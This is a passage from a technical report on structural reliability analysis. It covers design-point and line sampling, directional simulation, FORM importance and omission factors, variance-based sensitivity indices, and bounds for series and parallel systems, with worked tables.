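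*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a search that finds every point the mixture needs. The search finds the nearest failure, removes the half-space beyond the tangent plane there, and repeats with the failures that remain until none are left. The points it finds are called dominating points, and their half-spaces together cover the whole failure region. This limits the weights, because a failure in the half-space of point k has a weight of at most exp(−βₖ²/2)/ωₖ.

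Bai and colleagues prove that, for piecewise linear models with normal inputs, the second moment divided by pf² grows no faster than a polynomial in the failure threshold. The number of draws needed therefore stays manageable even as pf shrinks exponentially. But the proof requires an optimiser that can establish that no failures remain. That is possible in principle for the networks and decision trees they study, because their equations are known, but not for a simulator that only returns g at chosen points.

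### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should ask for every design point found, its distance from the origin and the starting points of the searches. The usual sampling statistics cannot replace this list. If the analyst in the two-sided example submitted 1,000 draws around +3, the checks would give these results:

| Check | Result | Does it reveal the missing failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 5.8% | No |
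| Share of draws that fail | about half | No |
| Largest single weight | about 0.011 | No |
| Comparison with FORM | both give 0.00135 | No |
| Repeat with new random numbers | about 0.00135 again | No |
| New design-point search started near −3.2 | second point at 3.2 | Yes |
| 100 plain runs with doubled standard deviations | about 7 failures above 3 and 5 below −3.2 | Yes, 99.6% of the time |

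FORM and the sampler agree because both rely on the same design point. The last check works because doubling the scatter makes failures common without favouring any direction. Rashki and colleagues list increasing the input variances as one way to weaken a system artificially so that its failure probability is easier to estimate. This check works just as well when many inputs have no effect on failure, unlike a search over random directions.

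The weights and the share of failures are still worth requesting because they reveal other mistakes. If almost every draw fails, the centre may be too deep in the failure region. For a single design point, a failed draw with a weight above exp(−β²/2) lies on the origin's side of the tangent plane. The surface may bend towards the origin, or the draw may have reached another failure region. A reviewer should also ask how much of the estimate comes from the largest weight. For a flat surface at β = 3 with 340 draws, that share is at most about 2%, so a share of 30% would mean that the estimate depends on very few draws.

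Finally, the reviewer should ask for results under other plausible input distributions. For the truss, *A general framework* kept the distribution of each load fixed and changed only how the loads depend on one another. Ten million Monte Carlo runs gave a failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for independent loads and 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ for a Gaussian copula. A third model, with the same rank correlations as the Gaussian copula but with extreme loads that tend to occur together, gave 5.0 × 10⁻⁴. For that model, FORM gave 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ with only 108 runs, within about 3% of the Monte Carlo result. If extreme loads do tend to coincide, the Gaussian copula gives a probability about 15 times too low, even with ten million runs.

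## Sampling along lines and directions

In design-point sampling, each simulator run shows only whether one point fails. Line sampling uses a few runs to find where a line enters the failure region, then calculates the probability of failure along that line exactly. According to *Combination line sampling for structural reliability analysis* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2020), Hohenbichler and Rackwitz developed the idea in 1988 to correct FORM estimates. In *Reliability of structures in high dimensions, part I* (2004), Koutsourelakis, Pradlwarter and Schueller turned it into a standalone method for structures with many random variables.

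### Line sampling step by step

1. Choose a unit vector α that points towards failure, called the important direction. The direction of the design point is the natural choice. The direction in which g falls fastest at the origin takes less work to find.
2. Draw a standard normal vector u and remove its component along α, which leaves u⊥ = u − (α·u)α. This is a random point in the plane through the origin at right angles to α.
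3. Move from u⊥ parallel to α and find the distance d at which g(u⊥ + dα) = 0.
4. Record Φ(−d), the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds d.
5. After N lines, take the average, p̂ = (1/N) Σ Φ(−dᵢ), and compute the coefficient of variation δ from the spread of the recorded values.

The coordinates of standard normal space stay independent under rotation, so a point's position along α does not depend on its sideways position. Φ(−d) is therefore the exact failure probability for a given sideways position, and averaging it over all sideways positions gives pf. This holds for any α, so a poor direction does not bias the estimate, as long as step 4 accounts for every failure on the line.

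If the surface is flat and α is perpendicular to it, every line crosses at d = β. The variance is then zero, and a single line gives the exact failure probability, Φ(−β), for any number of inputs. On other surfaces, the random error comes only from differences in d between lines.

The 2004 algorithm combined the lines with a stepwise procedure that generates samples using random walks called Markov chains. A companion paper, *Reliability of structures in high dimensions. Part II. Theoretical validation* (2004), proves the algorithm's convergence rates and gives upper bounds on its coefficient of variation.

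### The hundred-input paraboloid

On the earlier paraboloid with β = 3 and pf = 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, a line crosses the surface at d = 3 + 0.01q, where q is the sum of the squares of its 99 sideways coordinates. The sum q has mean 99 and standard deviation 14, so about two-thirds of the lines cross between d = 3.85 and d = 4.13. Each of these lines contributes an amount that ranges from 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ at the near end to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ at the far end. The coefficient of variation for one line is 58%, so reaching a δ of 10% takes 34 lines.

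Each line needs several runs, usually six to eight according to de Angelis, Patelli and Beer (2014) in *Advanced Line Sampling for Efficient Robust Reliability Analysis*. Papaioannou and Straub use five in one example.

| Method | Samples for δ = 10% | Simulator runs |
|---|---|---|
| Line sampling | 34 lines | 170 to 270 |
| Design-point sampling | 1,100 points | 1,100 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2.6 million points | 2.6 million |

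The first two methods also need a direction. A finite-difference gradient at the origin takes 101 runs and on this surface points straight at the design point. Line sampling could use even fewer runs per line here, because g falls at a constant rate along α and two runs would locate each crossing. In general, the search for the crossing has to be fairly precise, because at a distance of 4, misplacing it by 0.01 changes that line's contribution by about 4%.

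### What a poor direction costs

Suppose the surface is flat but the lines run at an angle θ to the best direction. Papaioannou and Straub derive the variance of a single line's contribution, which is

Var[Φ(−d)] = ∫ exp(−β²/(1 + r)) / (2π√(1 − r²)) dr, taken from r = 0 to r = sin²θ.

The printed formula has 1 − cos θ as the upper limit, but the derivation leads to 1 − cos²θ, which is sin²θ. For β = 3, the table compares line sampling along a wrong direction with design-point sampling centred 3 units from the origin in that same direction.

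| Error in direction | Lines for δ = 10% | Runs at seven per line | Design-point draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 7 | 340 |
| 10° | 37 | 260 | 480 |
| 20° | 210 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| 30° | 820 | 5,700 | 4,700 |
| 45° | 4,400 | 31,000 | 67,000 |

Line sampling loses its advantage when the error in its direction reaches somewhere between 10 and 20 degrees. It regains the advantage at large errors, but both methods then need a lot of computation. At 90 degrees the lines run parallel to the surface, so each lies entirely in the safe region or entirely in the failure region, and the method is no better than plain Monte Carlo.

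### Updating and combining directions

Every line yields a point on the limit state surface, and that point may give a better direction. The advanced line sampling of de Angelis and colleagues turns α towards any crossing point that is closer to the origin than the best one so far, and keeps the results from the lines already processed. The method also moves from each line to its nearest unprocessed neighbour and starts the search at the distance where the previous line crossed, which reduces the number of model runs.

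In tests on a circular limit state with two inputs, the new method used about 65 runs and standard line sampling used 210, for broadly similar accuracy. The advantage shrank on spherical surfaces as the number of inputs grew. With four inputs, the new method used 94 runs and the standard method 215, while with 500 inputs they used 619 and 711. The standard method's count rises by exactly one run per input, which matches the number of runs needed to compute a finite-difference gradient at the start. With 500 inputs, that gradient accounts for most of the runs in both methods.

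De Angelis and colleagues also analysed a six-storey building under wind load, with 244 random inputs. Standard line sampling gave a failure probability of 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ from 30 lines and 180 runs, with a δ of 7.6%. The advanced version gave 1.42 × 10⁻⁴ from 62 runs, with a δ of 9.2%. Neither count can include the runs for a finite-difference gradient, which alone would take 245.

Papaioannou and Straub found that because advanced line sampling weights every line equally, including those from poor early directions, one unusually short line among these can inflate the estimate. In theory, each direction's estimate should be weighted in inverse proportion to its variance. But estimating those variances from a few lines would bias the result downwards, because low probability estimates tend to come with low variance estimates and so would receive too much weight. Their combination line sampling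 instead weights direction k by NₖΦ(−dₖ), which requires no extra runs. Here Nₖ is the number of lines for direction k, and dₖ is the distance from the origin to the surface along that direction.

Their first test used a curved surface with two inputs and an initial direction 45 degrees from the best one. With 50 lines, the new weights reduced δ from 21% to 7%. When the initial direction was only 18 degrees off, the weights reduced δ from 7% to 6%. Another test added high-frequency noise to g, which gave four of the six components of the initial gradient the wrong sign. With 150 lines, δ was 84% for a fixed direction, 21% for advanced line sampling and 14% with the new weights.

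Papaioannou and Straub limit both adaptive methods to problems with a moderate number of inputs. This limit follows from the geometry. With 100 inputs, a line typically passes about 10 units from the origin, so its crossing point is at least that far away. If the surface is flat with β = 3, even a direction that is off by 60 degrees reaches it at a distance of 6. A typical line can therefore improve the direction only if the direction is already off by about 70 degrees or more.

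### Lines that cross several times

If a line enters the failure region at d₁ and leaves it at d₂, its contribution is Φ(−d₁) − Φ(−d₂), and each further failed stretch adds a term of the same form. De Angelis and colleagues use only the nearest crossing and treat everything beyond it as failed. They note that this can only overestimate the line's failure probability, but that is true only if there are no failures in the opposite direction. In the earlier example with failures above 3 and below −3.2, searching only in the positive direction misses a third of the failure probability. Extending the search backwards along the same line gives the exact total.

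Searching the whole line does not help when the important failures lie to one side. In the earlier example, the system fails if u₁ reaches 4 or u₂ reaches 5. If the analyst has found only the design point at (0, 5), the lines run parallel to the nearer boundary, u₁ = 4. All but about one in 32,000 lines cross into failure at a distance of 5, so a hundred lines will almost always give the same result. The computed δ is then zero, but the estimate is 110 times too low, as it was with subset simulation.

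Rashki and colleagues warn that the important direction may not lead to the failure region that matters, especially with many inputs. If several regions are known, the analyst can use a separate important direction for each, but has to avoid counting the same failures twice.

### Directional simulation

Directional simulation sends rays outwards from the origin instead of using parallel lines. It relies on the fact that a standard normal vector's direction and length are independent. All directions are equally likely, and the squared length has a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of inputs. The analyst draws a standard normal vector, divides it by its length to get a direction, and finds the radius r at which the ray in that direction reaches failure. The ray contributes the probability that the squared length exceeds r². For even n, Ditlevsen and Madsen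 give this in closed form:

P(χ²ₙ > r²) = exp(−r²/2) Σ (r²/2)^q / q!, summed from q = 0 to n/2 − 1.

The average contribution over many rays estimates pf. A ray that never reaches failure contributes zero, and one that enters the failure region and then leaves it contributes only the probability between the two crossings. Ditlevsen and Madsen suggest also searching in the opposite direction for each ray and treating the average of the two results as one observation.

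István Deák used the method in 1980 to compute multivariate normal probabilities. In 1984 Hasofer told Ove Ditlevsen that it could be useful for structural reliability, and Ditlevsen developed it with Peter Bjerager and others.

Directional simulation works best when the surface is nearly a sphere around the origin. For a system that is safe only within 3 units of the origin, every ray gives the same value, so one ray is enough. For the same system with two inputs, line sampling would need nearly 3,000 lines for a δ of 10%, even when including the failure regions at both ends of each line.

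Flat surfaces are much harder. For β = 3, reaching a δ of 10% takes about 510 rays with two inputs, 8,900 with ten and 46,000 with a hundred, compared with 74,000 samples for plain Monte Carlo. With a hundred inputs, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to α, and a typical ray that reaches the surface meets it about 30 units or more from the origin, so far beyond typical draws that the ray contributes practically nothing.

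The curvature of the hundred-input paraboloid makes this worse. Only about one ray in 2,400 meets the failure region, and reaching a δ of 10% takes 1.7 million rays. At five to eight runs per ray, the total is 9 to 14 million runs, several times as many as for plain Monte Carlo.

Choosing directions near the design point more often, and reweighting to correct for this, reduces the problem. *Probability Integration by Directional Simulation* (Bjerager, 1988) bases such a scheme on FORM and SORM results. Ditlevsen and Madsen test a similar idea on a frame with four random yield moments and a collapse probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. For the same number of samples, their best version had about a quarter of the standard deviation of uniform directional simulation. It therefore needed about a sixteenth as many samples for the same accuracy, but each sample took longer to compute, so computing time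 fell by a factor of about three.

Other versions reduce the number of simulator runs. *An adaptive directional importance sampling method for structural reliability* (Grooteman, 2011) uses the real model only for the most important directions and a fitted surrogate for the rest. *Finite Element-Based Structural Reliability Assessment Using Efficient Directional Simulation* (2005) replaces random directions with a deterministic set of points and uses neural networks to focus the simulations. *Reliability analysis with Metamodel Line Sampling* (2016) combines line sampling with a surrogate.

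### Choosing between the methods

- Line sampling is the best choice when g varies smoothly, most failures lie in one direction, and the analyst knows that direction to within about 10 degrees. The number of inputs matters little once the direction is known. Comparing the results of separate design-point searches gives some idea of how accurate the direction is.
- Design-point sampling is safer when the direction is less certain, and simpler when the simulator reports only "safe" or "failed". A line search then has to keep halving an interval, which takes nine runs to narrow 5 units down to 0.01. Design-point draws can also all run at once on separate processors, whereas each run in a line search depends on the previous one.
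- When there are several known design points, a mixture of sampling densities centred on them is usually easier than several sets of lines, because its weights already allow for overlapping failure regions.
- Directional simulation suits problems with up to about ten inputs, particularly when failures may surround the origin. Bjerager also recommends it as a check on FORM and SORM. In a two-input example by Rashki and colleagues, ten design-point searches from random starts all missed the most important failure region. A hundred evenly spaced rays would have checked every direction at intervals of 3.6 degrees.
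- With hundreds of inputs and no reliable direction, none of these methods is a safe choice. Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, warn that procedures that work well with few inputs may become impractical with many. Plain Monte Carlo remains valid if the analyst can afford the runs.

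## Which inputs drive the failure probability

An analyst who has found the design point can rank the inputs by importance without running the simulator again. The squared components of the direction vector α are the importance factors, which sum to 1. For the bar with mean strength 200 and mean load 100, α is (−0.555, 0.832), so the factors are 0.31 for strength and 0.69 for load.

Ditlevsen and Madsen interpret these factors as shares of a variance. Near the design point, FORM replaces g with a linear function, which after rescaling is

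M = β − α₁u₁ − … − αₙuₙ.

Each uᵢ has variance 1, so M has variance α₁² + … + αₙ² = 1, and αᵢ² is the share of that variance that comes from uᵢ. In the bar example, an extra kilonewton of load brings the bar as close to failure as a missing kilonewton of strength. The load has the larger factor only because its standard deviation is 30 kN, against 20 kN for strength. The ranking therefore depends on the assumed scatter as well as on the physics.

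The importance factors apply to one failure threshold. OpenTURNS's *Importance factors from FORM method* distinguishes them from measures of each input's contribution to the output's overall variance, and the two can rank inputs differently. In the earlier example that fails when x₁x₂ reaches 10, the normal input x₂ alone explains half the variance of the product, the exponential input x₁ alone explains none, and their interaction explains the other half. But x₁ has the larger importance factor, 0.58 compared with 0.42 for x₂, because its longer upper tail contributes more to extreme products.

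### How β responds to a design change

Engineers also need to know how much a particular change would help. For an independent normal input with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, Ditlevsen and Madsen derive

dβ/dμᵢ = −αᵢ/σᵢ,
dβ/dσᵢ = −βαᵢ²/σᵢ.

For a fixed parameter θ in the limit state function, such as a length or a thickness, the derivative is

dβ/dθ = (∂g/∂θ) / |∇g|,

with both terms evaluated at the design point in standard normal space. The search has already produced the gradient, so each fixed parameter takes only one extra run.

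If the engineer scales the bar's cross-section by a factor a, then g = aR − S. At the design point, R is 169.2 and |∇g| is 36.1, so dβ/da = 169.2/36.1 = 4.69. The table compares this option with three others.

| Change | β from the derivative | Exact β | Exact pf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0.0028 |
| Standard deviation of strength 5 kN lower | 2.99 | 2.98 | 0.0014 |
| Mean strength 10 kN higher | 3.05 | 3.05 | 0.0011 |
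| Standard deviation of load 5 kN lower | 3.09 | 3.12 | 0.0009 |
| Cross-section 10% larger | 3.24 | 3.23 | 0.0006 |

The engineer can weigh each gain against its cost. Stricter quality control could make the strength less variable, but the engineer may not be able to control how much the load varies.

Ditlevsen and Madsen recommend extrapolating β or the logarithm of pf, because pf itself usually follows a strongly curved line. For the larger cross-section, a straight-line extrapolation of pf gives −0.0012, which is impossible for a probability. Extrapolating β gives 0.00059 and extrapolating ln pf gives 0.00066, both close to the exact value of 0.00063.

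The elasticity of β is a relative version of the derivative that allows comparisons between parameters with different units. John Dalsgaard Sørensen's lecture notes, *Structural reliability*, define it as (dβ/dθ)(θ/β), the percentage change in β for a 1% change in θ. In the notes' example, a six-metre beam fails if it bends by more than a hundredth of its length. The load, material stiffness and moment of inertia are random, and β is 3.15. The elasticity for the length is −2.0, so making the beam 1% longer lowers β by about 2% and raises the failure probability by nearly a quarter.

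### Replacing a random input with a fixed value

Fixing unimportant inputs makes an analysis simpler and cheaper. If the analyst fixes input i at its median, where uᵢ = 0, the mean of M stays at β but its standard deviation falls from 1 to √(1 − αᵢ²). The reliability index therefore rises by the factor

1/√(1 − αᵢ²).

Treating the bar's strength as fixed raises β from 2.77 to 3.33, a factor of 1.20, and underestimates the failure probability by a factor of more than six. H. O. Madsen introduced this ratio of β values, called the omission factor, in 1988.

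Fixing an input with |αᵢ| below 0.14 (an importance factor below 0.02) changes β by less than 1%. The error in pf is larger. At β = 3, overestimating β by 1% makes pf 9% too low, and at β = 4.8 it makes pf 21% too low. Errors also accumulate when the analyst fixes several inputs, because the formula then uses the sum of their αᵢ². Fixing one input with αᵢ = 0.14 raises β by about 1%, but fixing twenty such inputs raises it by 28%.

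A better fixed value is uᵢ = βαᵢ/2, halfway between the input's median and its value at the design point. The relative error in β is only about αᵢ⁴/8. For the moment of inertia in Sørensen's beam, where αᵢ is −0.36, this reduces the error from 7% to 0.2%. Ditlevsen and Madsen use the same substitution to speed up the design-point search. After the first step, the analyst fixes the inputs with small αᵢ at these halfway values and updates the values as β changes, so no extra runs are needed to compute those inputs' gradients. The analyst then checks the result with a last step in which every input is random again.

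### Interactions in the failure event

The importance factors divide the variance of the linearised g, but an engineer may care more about whether failure occurs. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity analysis and the FORM α-factors* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2021) connects the factors to two measures based on the failure indicator I, which is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the variance of I that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the value of input i. The total-effect index Tᵢ, which includes all interactions involving input i, is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned every input except i.

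For a flat surface and independent inputs, both follow from β and αᵢ alone:

Sᵢ = 1/[pf(1 − pf)] · ∫ φ₂(r) dr, taken from r = 0 to αᵢ²,
Tᵢ = 1/[pf(1 − pf)] · ∫ φ₂(r) dr, taken from r = 1 − αᵢ² to 1,

where φ₂(r) = exp(−β²/(1 + r)) / (2π√(1 − r²)), the integrand that gave the variance of line sampling. Since φ₂ is never negative, Sᵢ, Tᵢ and αᵢ² all rank the inputs in the same order. But φ₂ is tiny near r = 0 and climbs steeply towards r = 1, so the first-order indices are small and the total-effect indices are large.

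For the bar, the first-order indices are 0.025 for strength and 0.19 for load, and the total-effect indices are 0.81 and 0.97. Interaction between strength and load accounts for the remaining 78% of the variance. Even with the load at its design-point value of 169.2 kN, the bar would fail only 6% of the time, because failure also requires low strength.

Papaioannou and Straub tested the formulas on a steel column 7.5 metres long with a slight initial bend. FORM gave a failure probability of 8.19 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 8.35 × 10⁻⁵ from Monte Carlo. The indices below come from Monte Carlo, which took seven billion evaluations of g. The FORM formulas needed no further evaluations, and their total-effect indices were all within 0.014 of the Monte Carlo values.

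| Input | αᵢ² | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow load | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Initial bend | 0.18 | 0.004 | 0.74 |
| Yield strength | 0.037 | 0.0005 | 0.36 |
| Permanent load | 0.015 | 0.0002 | 0.24 |
| Stiffness of the steel | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.21 |

The snow load is clearly the input to measure better, but which inputs to fix is less obvious. An analyst who needs only pf can use the omission factor to decide, since it is less strict than the total-effect index. The steel's stiffness has an omission factor of only 1.006, and fixing it would lower pf by about 9%, even though its total-effect index of 0.21 seems too large to ignore. Stiffness affects which columns fail more than how many fail. For small αᵢ, the total-effect index is roughly 0.56β|αᵢ|, so it falls much more slowly than αᵢ².

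For a 23-rod truss, FORM gave a failure probability of 0.028, and Monte Carlo gave 0.043. The indices were less accurate than for the column, but they still ranked the inputs correctly. Papaioannou and Straub advise against using the formulas for strongly nonlinear problems where FORM is likely to be inaccurate.

### Dependent inputs

When inputs depend on each other, a coordinate u can combine several of them, and αᵢ² no longer measures the contribution of a single input. In Haukaas's example of a correlated strength R and load S, the factors depend on which input is converted first, although β is 1.15 in both cases. Converting the strength first gives R − S = 10 − 8.66u₂, with factors of 0 for strength and 1 for the part of the load that strength does not predict. Converting the load first gives R − S = 10 − 7.5u₁ + 4.33u₂, with factors of 0.75 for load and 0.25 for the part of the strength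 that load does not predict.

Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, use this ambiguity. The first input in the order keeps its full effect, including what it shares with the others, while the last keeps only its independent effect. In Haukaas's example, strength has a full effect of 0 and an independent effect of 0.25, while load has a full effect of 0.75 and an independent effect of 1. The analyst needs only n of the n! possible orders to get both effects for all n inputs.

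Ehre and colleagues compute the corresponding indices for the failure event from failed draws that a sampling method has already produced. In a test with three correlated inputs, the first input was much more important than the second when measured by independent effect, but almost equal to it when measured by full effect. The method used 40,000 evaluations of g, compared with at least 2.5 million for two earlier methods. Its total-effect indices were less reliable and showed significant errors with only four inputs.

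Shapley effects give each input a single number instead. An input's Shapley effect is the variance it adds, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be included. For the linear g in Haukaas's example, the effects are 0.125 for strength and 0.875 for load. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) estimates such effects for the failure event from one sample of failures, for problems with more than about ten inputs. The effects are never negative and add up to 1, but they cannot separate interaction from dependence. They can also give a positive share to an input that has no influence on the system, if it is correlated with one that does.

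A simpler option is to add up αᵢ² within each group of mutually dependent inputs. Ditlevsen and Madsen point out that this sum is the group's share of the variance if the groups are uncorrelated with each other.

### A soil slope with 200 inputs

The soil slope in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* shows how the factors work with many inputs. The slope is three metres high, and its strength varies from place to place. Cohesion, which binds the soil together, and the friction angle each vary as a random field built from 100 modes. Each mode is a fixed spatial pattern multiplied by one standard normal input.

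Since u* = βα, an input's importance factor is its share of the squared distance to the design point. The cohesion modes account for 86% of this squared distance, and the first five modes account for 78%. At the design point, cohesion averages 0.86 of its mean and falls to 0.72 in a weak zone below the slope face, while the friction angle stays close to its mean of 20 degrees. Three surrogate models gave design-point directions within about 6 degrees of each other, so the ranking does not depend much on the choice of surrogate.

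Treating only five inputs as random and fixing the other 195 at their medians would raise β by 13%, from 1.23 to 1.39, and lower the FORM probability from 0.109 to 0.082. With the same shares at β = 3, the probability would be too low by a factor of four.

Cohesion's 86% share also depends on the order in which the model generates the two fields. The model generates the cohesion field first, then builds the friction field from it with a correlation of −0.5. Cohesion's share therefore includes the effect of the part of friction that is correlated with it, and friction's share covers only the independent part. If both fields influenced the slope in the same spatial pattern, generating friction first would raise cohesion's share to about 98%. Cohesion dominates either way, partly because its coefficient of variation in the model is 0.3, three times that of the friction angle.

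### When the factors mislead

All these results depend on approximating the failure surface as flat at a single design point. Vořechovský cautions that the factors may be inadequate when there are several design points or the surface is strongly curved. Earlier examples in this report show how large the errors can be.

In the weld example, the weld accounts for 95% of the squared distance to the defective bars' design point, but none of the squared distance to the sound bars' design point. Neither figure describes the whole system, where halving the defect rate would cut pf by a quarter. An analyst should therefore report the factors separately for each design point, along with that point's contribution to pf. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) combines several design points into one set of indices without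 further model runs. *Efficient variance-based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2024) instead uses sampling to extend the idea behind α to several failure regions.

When the failure surface is curved, importance factors can miss the effect of many inputs at once. On the hundred-input paraboloid, the direction of the design point has an importance factor of 1, and the 99 sideways directions have importance factors of 0 and omission factors of exactly 1. Fixing all 99 leaves only FORM's estimate, which is 35 times too high, even though their omission factors suggest that fixing them is harmless.

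The importance factors are also wrong when the design-point search fails. On the surface where HL-RF cycles between two points, either point would give u₁ a factor of 0.25, when the correct value is 0. In the two-margin example, a search that stops at (0, 5) assigns all the importance to u₂, although u₁ causes 99% of failures.

Design-point sampling offers a check that does not assume a flat surface. For a parameter θ of the input distribution f, the derivative of pf is the average over all draws of

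qᵢ · ∂ln f(xᵢ)/∂θ,

where qᵢ is the weight of a failed draw and zero for a safe one. For the mean of an independent normal input, the second factor is (x − μ)/σ². The analyst can compute this from the existing draws and compare it with −φ(β)·dβ/dθ from FORM. A large difference means that the surface is not flat enough for the factors, though the check still misses any failure region that the draws never reach.

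This formula does not work for a fixed parameter in g, because changing the parameter moves the failure boundary but leaves f unchanged. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) handles this case when the simulator also returns the derivative of its output with respect to the parameter.

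## Failure defined by many limit states

Most structures can fail in several ways. A frame may sway sideways or its beam may collapse, and a substation may lose power only if two breakers fail together. The analyst writes a limit state function gᵢ for each failure mode and then combines them. The separate failure probabilities are not enough to calculate the overall failure probability, which also depends on how often the modes occur together.

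### Series systems, parallel systems and cut sets

A series system fails if any of its limit states fails. Examples are a truss with no spare bars and an image classifier that errs whenever any wrong class outscores the right one. A parallel system fails only if all its limit states fail, like a lift held by several cables that are each strong enough to hold it alone.

Other systems combine series and parallel arrangements. A cut set is a group of limit states whose joint failure makes the system fail, and it is minimal if every member is necessary. The system fails if any cut set fails, so it is a series system made of parallel systems. *System Reliability* (Haukaas, 2024) gives an example with four limit states and two minimal cut sets, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}.

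A single function, g, can describe the whole system. Within each cut set, the analyst takes the largest gᵢ, because that limit state is the last to fail. The system's g is the smallest of these values over all cut sets. Its surface has edges where the governing failure mode changes, which makes it hard to approximate. *Hierarchical Learning-Based System Decomposition for Time-Dependent Structural System Reliability Assessment* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one neural network per failure mode and another to combine their outputs. This method was more accurate than a single network trained on the whole system. Its mean error in predicted reliability was below 3.1% for a parallel system and below 1.23% for a portal frame.

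### Correlation from the direction vectors

FORM gives a reliability index βᵢ and a direction vector αᵢ for each limit state. The linearised limit state fails when Zᵢ = αᵢ·u reaches βᵢ. Each Zᵢ is a standard normal variable. Since the coordinates of u are independent with variance 1, only matching terms contribute to the covariance of two of these variables:

ρᵢⱼ = Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) = Σₖ αᵢₖαⱼₖ = αᵢ·αⱼ.

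The correlation between two linearised limit states is therefore the dot product of their direction vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. In the frame that Trần and Staat analysed, this cosine is 0.88 for the design points of two collapse modes, sway and combined sway-and-beam, so the two modes often occur together.

Limit states with perpendicular directions are independent. The earlier bar with a possible weld defect has two cut sets. In the first, the load exceeds the strength of a sound bar. In the second, the weld is defective and the load exceeds the reduced strength. The weld has its own coordinate, so its direction is perpendicular to that of the reduced-strength limit state, and the two probabilities in the second cut set multiply. Adding the probabilities of the two cut sets and subtracting that of their overlap gives the exact value of 0.0056, as before.

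### The first-order system estimate

In 1983 Hohenbichler and Rackwitz published a first-order estimate for systems of m limit states:

series system: pf ≈ 1 − Φₘ(β; R),
parallel system: pf ≈ Φₘ(−β; R).

Here β is the list of reliability indices and R is the matrix of correlations ρᵢⱼ. Φₘ(b; R) is the probability that m standard normal variables with these correlations all fall below their limits in b. The series formula also works for a single limit state with several design points, as Papaioannou and Straub point out. In that case it is an alternative to sampling from several centres.

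Papaioannou and Straub tested the series formula on a frame with four collapse modes, three random yield moments and one random load. The formula gave a failure probability of 5.57 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 5.32 × 10⁻⁴ from 100 million Monte Carlo samples. It doesn't need the structural model once FORM has finished, but Φₘ can still be hard to evaluate. Here that evaluation also took 100 million samples to converge, probably because the modes were strongly correlated.

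For a general system, the analyst can add the probabilities of the cut sets, subtract the joint probabilities of every pair, add those of every triple, and so on. With 25 cut sets, this sum has more than 33 million terms, so engineers often compute bounds instead.

### Bounds that need only pairs

Let pᵢ be the probability that mode i occurs. For a series system, the simplest bounds are

max pᵢ ≤ pf ≤ Σ pᵢ.

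The lower bound is exact if the most likely mode occurs in every failure, and the upper bound is exact if no two modes ever occur together. Cornell applied these bounds to structures in *Bounds on the Reliability of Structural Systems* (1967).

Narrower bounds use the probability pᵢⱼ that modes i and j both occur. Suppose the analyst adds the modes one at a time. Mode i contributes only those failures in which no earlier mode has occurred. Its overlap with any single earlier mode is not new, so the contribution is at most pᵢ minus the largest such overlap. Subtracting every overlap with earlier modes may remove some failures more than once, so the result is a lower bound on the contribution, which also cannot be negative. Adding up the contributions gives

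p₁ + Σᵢ₌₂ max(0, pᵢ − Σⱼ<ᵢ pᵢⱼ) ≤ pf ≤ Σ pᵢ − Σᵢ₌₂ maxⱼ<ᵢ pᵢⱼ.

These are the Kounias–Hunter–Ditlevsen bounds. According to Ditlevsen and Madsen, the statistician E. G. Kounias published them in 1968, but structural engineers did not learn of that work until the early 1980s. In the meantime, Erik Vanmarcke published the upper bound in 1973 and Ditlevsen published the lower bound in 1979.

The argument never uses the probability that three or more modes occur together. For linearised limit states, each pair requires only a one-dimensional integral:

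pᵢⱼ = Φ(−βᵢ)Φ(−βⱼ) + ∫ exp[−(βᵢ² + βⱼ² − 2rβᵢβⱼ) / (2(1 − r²))] / (2π√(1 − r²)) dr, taken from r = 0 to ρᵢⱼ.

The bounds depend on the order of the modes. Every order gives valid bounds, so the analyst can try several and keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

### Three limit states at β = 3

Suppose a series system has three limit states, each with β = 3, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Each pᵢ is 1.35 × 10⁻³, so the simple bounds are 1.35 × 10⁻³ and 4.05 × 10⁻³. The integral gives 8.19 × 10⁻⁵ for each pair. The lower bound subtracts three of these overlaps from the sum and the upper bound subtracts two:

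lower bound: 4.05 × 10⁻³ − 3 × 8.19 × 10⁻⁵ = 3.80 × 10⁻³,
upper bound: 4.05 × 10⁻³ − 2 × 8.19 × 10⁻⁵ = 3.89 × 10⁻³.

Ditlevsen and Madsen also give a way to bound the pair probability with only a table of Φ. If mode j is exactly at its limit, the reliability index of mode i becomes (βᵢ − ρβⱼ)/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.73 here. The pair probability then lies between Φ(−3)Φ(−1.73) and twice that value. This range widens the system bounds to 3.71 × 10⁻³ and 3.94 × 10⁻³.

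An exact answer is available because all the correlations are equal. Each Zᵢ can be written as √ρ times a shared normal variable x plus an independent part. For a fixed x the three modes are independent, so one integral over x is enough:

pf = 1 − ∫ Φ((3 + √ρ·x)/√(1 − ρ))³ φ(x) dx = 3.82 × 10⁻³.

The table repeats the calculation for other correlations and adds the probability that all three modes occur together.

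| Correlation | Pairwise bounds | Any mode occurs (series) | All three occur (parallel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.04 to 4.05 × 10⁻³ | 4.04 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.5 | 3.80 to 3.89 × 10⁻³ | 3.82 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
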